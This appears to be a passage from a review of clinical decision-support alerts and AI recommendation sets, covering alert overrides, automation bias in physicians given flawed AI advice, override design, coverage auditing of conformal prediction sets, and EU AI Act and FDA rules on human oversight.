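*Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025) reports how many alerts pharmacists judged relevant to patients at Erlangen University Hospital in Germany. Before installing the software, the hospital switched off 12 of its 19 kinds of check. Of the remaining seven, four could interrupt an order and three displayed results only on request. The software still generated 1,799 alerts for 160 patients. The pharmacists checked 647 of these, mostly those marked severe, and found that 535 were medically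 correct but only 105, or 16% of those checked, mattered for the patient concerned.

Candesartan and spironolactone taken together can raise potassium to a dangerous level. A warning about this combination is correct, but it adds little if the patient's latest potassium result is normal.

The pharmacists also found many problems that the software had missed, and 158 of their 244 recommendations to doctors did not come from an alert. Doctors accepted 92.2% of the recommendations, so they were willing to change a prescription when someone had first checked that the advice fitted the patient. A pharmacist on a ward round can also explain the advice and answer questions, so relevance may not be the only reason for the difference.

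Ray and colleagues suggest, as a rough test, that if fatigue were the main cause of overrides, doctors would override all types of alert at similar rates, whether or not they were relevant. The Alabama figures fit this pattern, since doctors overrode alerts for life-threatening and minor reactions at almost the same rate. In the intensive care figures, however, staff accepted almost every alert of one type and hardly any of another. Fatigue and irrelevant alerts are probably both problems, and a long run of irrelevant alerts could itself lead doctors to stop reading them.

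### Showing fewer alerts

The obvious remedy is to interrupt only when the danger is serious. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports what happened at a hospital that sorted its alerts into three levels:

| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

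Removing the reminders would have cut the number of alerts by 42% and the number of intercepted prescriptions by about 1%. But the alert levels covered different kinds of problem, so the table doesn't show that doctors would heed a reminder if it were relabelled as a warning. An intercepted prescription also would not necessarily have injured the patient.

The best trial of narrower alerts took place in nine Dutch intensive care units, which switched in random order to software that warned only about drug combinations considered high-risk in intensive care. Among 9,887 patients, the number of high-risk combinations given fell from 35.6 to 26.2 per 1,000 drug administrations. After adjustment for differences between units and patients, the reduction was 12% (uncertainty interval 5% to 18%). Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU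 Patients, Study Suggests* (2024) also reports that monitoring improved when doctors could not avoid a risky combination, and patients left intensive care sooner.

Only five of the nine units had interaction alerts before the trial. In the other four, the trial compared tailored alerts with none, so the 12% does not reflect only the benefit of removing irrelevant alerts. The main outcome was how often patients received risky combinations, not how often they were injured.

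Using more information about the patient can greatly raise acceptance. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined alerts about patients who are genetically slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%), and the rate stayed between 60% and 66% every year from 2020 to 2024. They accepted only 40% of alerts for patients who had taken this kind of painkiller before, compared with 96% for all other patients. Past use may be a poor reason to override these alerts, since a patient who took a short course safely could still be harmed by a longer one.

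#### Filtering by machine learning

Another approach is to let a program learn which prescriptions look wrong. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* tested MedGuard, which flags prescriptions that don't match the patient's recorded diagnoses. It issued alerts on 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, and doctors accepted 56.55% of the alerts. A similar program, MedAware, had an alert rate of 0.4% and an acceptance rate of 43% in a hospital ward.

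These rates are far better than those of most rule-based software, but doctors accepted some of MedGuard's alerts by adding a missing diagnosis to the record, which leaves the treatment unchanged. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the alerts made patients safer.

What the program learns to predict also matters. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, a 2024 review, lists models that predict prescribing errors and models that predict how users will respond to an alert. A filter built on the second kind of model hides alerts that doctors would probably override. In the US intensive care units, such a filter would have hidden nearly all the dose alerts, because staff overrode 96.8% of them, even though most of those overrides were wrong. A designer should train the filter on reviewers' judgements instead, although these are slower and more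 expensive to collect.

*Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* uses machine learning to suggest exceptions to existing rules. One would stop cholesterol-screening reminders for hospice patients. A doctor can read each suggestion and reject it if it makes no medical sense.

#### Whether patients benefit

Few studies measure how alerts affect patients; only five of the 44 that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed measured clinical outcomes. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (*Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, 2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients to compare care with and without interaction alerts. The alerts roughly doubled the odds that prescribers changed what they did. The odds of a harmful interaction were 14% lower with alerts, but the uncertainty interval ran from 44% lower to 34%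 higher. Death rates were 0.14% with alerts and 0.07% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Interaction alerts may prevent some injuries, but the trials have not shown that they do. This makes it easier to justify cutting the number of alerts, although a hospital still has to check that it isn't removing the few that matter.

### Accepting wrong advice

Doctors who dismiss nearly every drug alert can still readily trust a suggested diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

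| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the figures measure how people respond to advice presented as coming from an AI. Real systems may make different errors.

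*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial in which 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six invented cases. They could consult or ignore advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group's advice was free of errors, while the other's contained serious planted errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

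The newsletter AI-Rx reports average scores of 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. It also reports a 14-point reduction, which is probably an adjusted estimate, since the averages differ by 11.6 points. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 23 points. The accuracy of physicians' first-choice diagnoses was 18.3 points lower overall with flawed advice.

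Because the trial had no group without AI, it measures how much worse flawed advice is than perfect advice, not whether these physicians would have done better alone. It does show that training and the freedom to refuse the advice were not enough to protect them from its errors.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested a possible remedy in a follow-up trial. Seventy-two physicians judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations again contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings behind the colours. Physicians who saw these cues scored significantly higher than those who did not.

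This remedy may work less well on errors that AI systems make naturally. Other models can probably detect a planted error, but they may be prone to the same natural errors and approve them. The teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* were misled much more often when several AIs agreed on a wrong answer.

Evidence from real care is more reassuring, though indirect. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some specialists saw patients who had first talked to a chatbot. If doctors had been copying its assessments, their notes should have looked different from those of other doctors. A program trained to tell the two sets of notes apart did little better than chance, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. However, the notes would also look the same if the doctors had ignored the chatbot, so the trial doesn't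 show how they would respond to a wrong diagnosis they took seriously.

### Does a list of diagnoses widen the search?

A list could remind a doctor of an illness they had forgotten, or lead them to stop looking once they have read it. The experiments with clinicians do not show which happens more often.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians included a correct diagnosis among their top three more often with AI than without it. The AI made suggestions during the consultation, while physicians were still forming ideas, so they had time to follow up an unfamiliar possibility. The improvement shows that the suggestions added some correct diagnoses, but a physician could improve the score in the same way by replacing all three of their own ideas with the system's and considering nothing else.

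To separate the two effects, researchers would have to ask doctors for their own list first and include cases where the system's list omits the right illness. The lay people in Babbar and colleagues' small experiment nearly always picked a listed label, even when all the labels were wrong. Doctors know much more about illness than those participants knew about the photographs, but the mammogram results suggest that knowledge only partly protects them.

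### What carries over to recommendation sets

A prescribing alert and a recommendation set reach the doctor at different moments, and this changes which mistake is easier to make:

| | Alert that interrupts an order | Set offered before a choice |
|---|---|---|
| What the doctor has decided | which drug to give | nothing yet |
| What happens if the doctor ignores it | the original order goes ahead | the doctor has to find an option alone |
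| The easier mistake | dismissing a correct warning | accepting a wrong option |

Alert override rates of 80% or 99% are a poor guide to how often doctors would choose an option outside a recommended set, because overriding an alert takes a click and lets doctors keep their own plan, while going outside a set takes more thought than picking from it. The experiments that showed doctors wrong diagnoses are more relevant, although most of them tested one suggestion at a time.

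Mandatory alerts are the closest equivalent to a binding recommendation set, since both are meant to stop the doctor from going ahead with a forbidden option. The 96.9% interception rate for these alerts shows that hospitals can enforce a restriction, but it doesn't measure whether the restriction was right in each case.

The findings about relevance probably do apply to treatment sets. A set that doesn't account for the patient's latest blood results could be medically correct and still useless, like most of the alerts in Erlangen. If the software keeps offering a drug the doctor has already rejected for that patient, the doctor has good reason to give its recommendations less attention. The software could record why the doctor rejected the drug and leave it out until something relevant changes, such as a test result.

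## Providing an override and monitoring the system in use

Doctors can dismiss most prescribing alerts with a click. Users of a recommendation set also need a way out, even if the set is binding and they use it only in emergencies. Designers can provide one in several ways:

| Way out | Cost to the user | What it records | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Other" option | a search through the full list | the answer the user preferred | users reject good sets, or never look beyond the list |
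| Reason field | time to choose or type a reason | the stated reason | users enter anything that clears the screen |
| Second reviewer | a phone call and a wait | a second opinion on the same case | nobody answers, or the reviewer approves everything |
| Delay | a fixed wait | whether the user still wants to override | urgent cases wait too |
| Full shutdown | the loss of all advice | who switched the system off, and when | nobody switches it back on |

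An "Other" button should open a searchable list of every option. If users can only click "Other", the log records that they rejected the set but not which option they preferred.

A mandatory delay may make a hasty user reconsider, but it slows users just as much when the override is right. It would be useless in a cockpit, where pilots have five seconds to respond.

Full shutdown is the only one of these options that helps when the whole system malfunctions. During a shutdown, the software can keep computing recommendation sets in the background so that the designer can check their coverage.

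### Asking for a reason

Reason fields often produce little information. At the two Saudi hospitals in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, the most common entry was "Physician Approved Override" (43.3%), which doesn't explain why the doctor overrode the alert. Doctors selected either this entry or no reason in 81% of overrides. They also typed 13,461 entries of their own, of which 68% were meaningless characters such as "CCCC".

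In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of 496 overridden drug-interaction alerts, primary care providers chose "other" for 19.7% of the overrides but typed an explanation for only 3.6%.

Menus for recording why a user overrode a recommendation seem to work better when the listed reasons fit the decision. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors who overrode it most often said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These answers suggest that the doctors had read the recommendation, and a reviewer can check later whether they did what they said.

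Having to give a reason can also change what doctors do. Two trials tested a prompt that asked doctors to justify prescribing antibiotics for respiratory infections. In the pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, prescriptions for infections that don't need antibiotics fell from 24.7% to 5.2%, but the fall was not significantly linked to the prompt. All the doctors had completed a training module too. Without a randomised comparison, the researchers might have credited the prompt with the whole fall.

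*The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* describes a larger trial that did find an effect. Inappropriate prescribing fell by 7.0 percentage points more with the prompt than without it (uncertainty interval 2.9 to 9.1). That figure doesn't measure whether the prompt also discouraged doctors from prescribing antibiotics that patients needed.

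### A hard stop that delayed treatment

A soft stop lets the user acknowledge a warning and continue. A hard stop blocks the order, sometimes until the user takes a substantial step such as consulting a pharmacist or specialist, as *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* explains.

Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a randomised trial of a nearly hard stop at two Philadelphia hospitals. The alert blocked orders that would combine warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with an antibiotic that makes bleeding on warfarin much more likely. Clinicians in the control group instead got the hospital's usual phone call from a pharmacist. Those who saw the alert could get past it by phoning the pharmacist or by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They gave that reason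 for only seven alerts.

The researchers counted a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 equivalent orders in the control group. The comparison may overstate the alert's effect, since a pharmacist's call could come more than ten minutes after the order. The alert's success rate declined steadily after the first three months.

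Four patients got drugs they needed late or not at all. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others got warfarin one and three days late. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the ethics board considered the delays serious enough to stop the trial early. The board had earlier doubted whether it was ethical to withhold the alert from the control group.

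About 8% of the 52 patients involved in the alerts had a harmful delay or omission. The trial did not establish how much bleeding the alert prevented, so it can't show whether the alert did more good than harm. The trial's measure of success could also include cases where a clinician gave up on a drug the patient needed.

The alert's wording may have contributed to the warfarin delays. The alert told clinicians who urgently needed the antibiotic to phone the pharmacy, but told those ordering warfarin only to stop the antibiotic. A designer should provide a way to override every block, and have someone follow up blocked orders within hours.

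Harm of this kind seems to be uncommon. Almost all of the 69 studies in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reported better prescribing, but one found more surgical infections after an alert was introduced to shorten preventive antibiotic courses in heart surgery.

### Checking coverage against the target

The coverage guarantee can fail once patients or equipment change, so someone has to check it regularly:

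1. Save each set, the threshold that produced it and the user's choice.
2. Select cases at random and find the right answer for each, from later test results or from specialists who have not seen the set.
3. Calculate the share of sets that contain the right answer and compare it with the target, allowing for chance.
4. Repeat the calculation for each important group, such as patients at one hospital or with one disease.
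5. Review samples of both overrides and acceptances.
6. Act on a shortfall according to limits chosen in advance, by widening the sets, recalibrating or switching the system off.

Suppose a hospital learns the right answers for 400 cases and finds that 30 sets omit them. Coverage is 370/400 = 92.5%, and the target is 95%. If true coverage were 95%, the hospital would expect 20 omissions, with a standard deviation of

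√(400 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 4.4

Thirty omissions is about 2.3 standard deviations above the expected number. The exact binomial probability of 30 or more is 1.9%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 95% uncertainty interval for true coverage is about 89.5% to 94.7%.

An unlucky calibration set could explain part of the gap. Even if the patients had not changed, a system calibrated on 1,000 cases would produce 30 or more omissions about 4% of the time. If the hospital repeated this check every month and reacted to 30 or more omissions, a system with exactly 95% coverage would have about a 21% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The hospital could reduce false alarms by using a stricter limit or confirming each shortfall with a second sample.

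The same 400 cases might look like this when the hospital separates them by scanner:

| Scanner | Cases | Omissions | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 320 | 16 | 95.0% |
| New | 80 | 14 | 82.5% |

The new scanner accounts for the whole shortfall. At 95% coverage, the chance of 14 or more omissions in 80 cases is less than one in 10,000. The hospital should recalibrate for the new scanner only, since a single new threshold would needlessly lengthen the sets for all other cases. If it checks 20 groups, though, it should expect about one to look significantly worse by chance at the usual 5% level.

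The cases used to check coverage must be a random sample because the ones whose correct answers happen to become known may be unusual. For example, doctors mostly order tests for illnesses they suspect, and a recommendation set may make them suspect the illnesses it lists. Coverage estimated from confirmed diagnoses would then be too high.

Random audits also provide enough information to keep updating the sets. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) gives a coverage guarantee for a system that receives the right answer with a fixed probability in each case and no other feedback on its sets. The guarantee holds even if the cases change in arbitrary ways.

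### Reviewing overrides and acceptances

Overrides are more likely to reveal omissions, so it makes sense to audit a larger share of them. The designer then has to correct for the difference. Suppose users handle 1,000 cases with a non-binding set:

| User's choice | Cases | Audited | Omissions found | Estimated omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the set | 900 | 90 | 2 | 20 |
| Outside the set | 100 | 50 | 20 | 40 |

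The estimate is 60 omissions in 1,000 cases, or 94% coverage. Pooling the audited cases without this correction would give 118/140, or about 84%. A hospital that audited only overrides would miss an estimated 20 of the 60 omissions, because in those cases the user accepted the bad set.

The same correction matters when reviewers judge whether overrides were justified. Two pharmacists reviewed 307 overrides from the Saudi hospitals and judged 79% of them appropriate. That figure doesn't describe overrides in general, because the pharmacists reviewed similar numbers of most alert types, while 80% of all alerts were duplicate-drug warnings. It is more useful to look at each type separately. The pharmacists judged 86.5% of the duplicate-drug overrides appropriate, compared with 43.2% of those for newly recorded allergies.

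Monitoring should also check whether users who appear to accept the system's advice later go against it. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override, because many physicians who seemed to accept an alert later placed the same order again.

Doctors can also accept a recommendation by accident. The blood-pressure alert preselected an order, and doctors signed only about a third of the orders they placed that way. In one case the order went through, and the patient later wrote to ask about a drug they had never taken. The doctor replied that it looked like a misunderstanding and removed the drug from the patient's record.

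Reviewers may also find that the software is at fault. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert meant for hospital admissions that also appeared when outpatient clinicians opened a patient's record. Those clinicians were right to override it, so training them would not have been a sensible response.

### Why choices from a binding set can't reveal its omissions

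When users must choose from the set, their recorded answer is always in it. In the example with 400 cases, coverage calculated from those answers would be 100%, even though 30 sets omitted the right answer.

Recalibrating on these answers makes the problem worse. All of them score at or below the current threshold, because they come from the sets. If the designer sets a new threshold at the 95th percentile of their scores, it will normally be lower than the old one, and the sets will shrink. Suppose the recorded answers have the same spread of scores as the right answers that the sets include. Each recalibration then multiplies true coverage by 0.95:

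coverage after k recalibrations = 0.95^(k+1)

Coverage falls from 95% to about 90% after one recalibration and 74% after five, while the log still shows 100%.

Using only confirmed right answers doesn't solve this if the system learns the right answer only when the set contains it. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, give the example of document search, where users can point to the right document only if the search has found it. They developed a method for this kind of feedback, but its guarantee assumes that all cases come from one unchanging population.

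*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) removes that assumption. Its algorithm treats each possible threshold as an arm of a bandit, as in the search for the best set width. If the set contains the right answer, the algorithm can compute which other thresholds would have included it. If the set omits the answer, the algorithm can infer that every narrower set would have omitted it too. Over a long enough run, the share of omissions approaches the target or falls below it.

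This method still requires knowing when a set has omitted the right answer, and a log of choices from a binding set doesn't contain that information. *Efficient Online Set-valued Classification with Bandit Feedback* (Wang and Qiao, 2024) studies a system that receives feedback only on whether one chosen label was right. Its method can estimate thresholds from this feedback, but someone has to check the chosen label against the truth.

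A designer can get some of the missing information by adding a "none of these is right" box, which users can tick even though they must still choose from the set. The ticks would show where to look for omissions, but random audits would still be needed because users can be wrong and will overlook some omissions.

### What the law requires

#### The European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. According to the text on activeMind.legal, overseers must be able to decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. They must also be able to stop the system and remain aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much.

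These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets these dates:

| High-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as employment, education and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The first date was originally 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. Systems already in use before the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

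Article 14 gives the people assigned to oversee a system the power to override its output, which would be hard to reconcile with a binding recommendation set that nobody can bypass. These people need not be the system's everyday users, so a hospital might argue that it complies if a senior doctor can lift the restriction. It isn't clear whether regulators would accept this, especially if the senior doctor takes hours to respond.

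A system can still count as high-risk under the EU AI Act when a person makes the final choice. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect the classification, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*.

#### The United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision-support software as a medical device. Its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026, explains which software falls outside this category. The guidance shows how the agency interprets the law but is not legally binding.

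Software must meet four criteria to avoid being classed as a device. It must not analyse medical images or certain other signals, and it must work from ordinary medical information. It must support a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. The professional must also be able to review the basis for the recommendations independently.

FDA's criterion that software support the professional's judgement allows a list of diagnoses or treatments, even a ranked one, but not a single specific recommendation. However, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. It has not defined how developers should decide when a single option is "clinically appropriate", according to the law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance*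 (2026).

Conformal sets may list several diagnoses for one patient and only one for the next. FDA gives an example of software that does the same, showing a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". A conformal set with one diagnosis does not establish that the alternatives are highly improbable, even at 95% coverage, so the developer would need separate evidence about those cases.

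A binding recommendation set would probably count as a device, since it directs the professional's judgement. Software for urgent decisions would probably count too, because FDA considers professionals unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. Device status does not prohibit these systems, but it makes them subject to FDA's oversight.

### Who answers for a hidden option

Suppose a patient is harmed because the set omitted the right diagnosis. The developer designed a system that was expected to omit it in some cases, the hospital adopted the system, and the doctor chose a wrong answer from the set.

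If the set was not binding, the doctor could have chosen a diagnosis outside it and will normally have to justify not doing so. Article 14 and the FDA's criteria both depend on people using their own judgement in this way. People may find that difficult, given how often participants in experiments picked a wrong answer from a plausible list.

If the set was binding, the doctor could not have entered the right diagnosis, so it seems unfair to blame them for that. Responsibility would more reasonably fall on whoever chose the permitted omission rate and whoever imposed the restriction. Responsibility is less clear if the doctor could have overridden the set by phoning a colleague but did not try.

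The law has not settled how to divide responsibility in these cases. Fines under the AI Act punish breaches of the Act and do not determine who compensates a patient. Whether FDA treats software as a device does not settle a malpractice claim. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, allows people to claim for harm caused by defective software without proving negligence. But it is debatable whether a system is defective if it omits the right answer in 5% of cases, the rate its developer stated.

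A court would need to know what the doctor could see and do at the time. The log should therefore include the options the system removed, any objection the doctor recorded, and how long an override would have taken.
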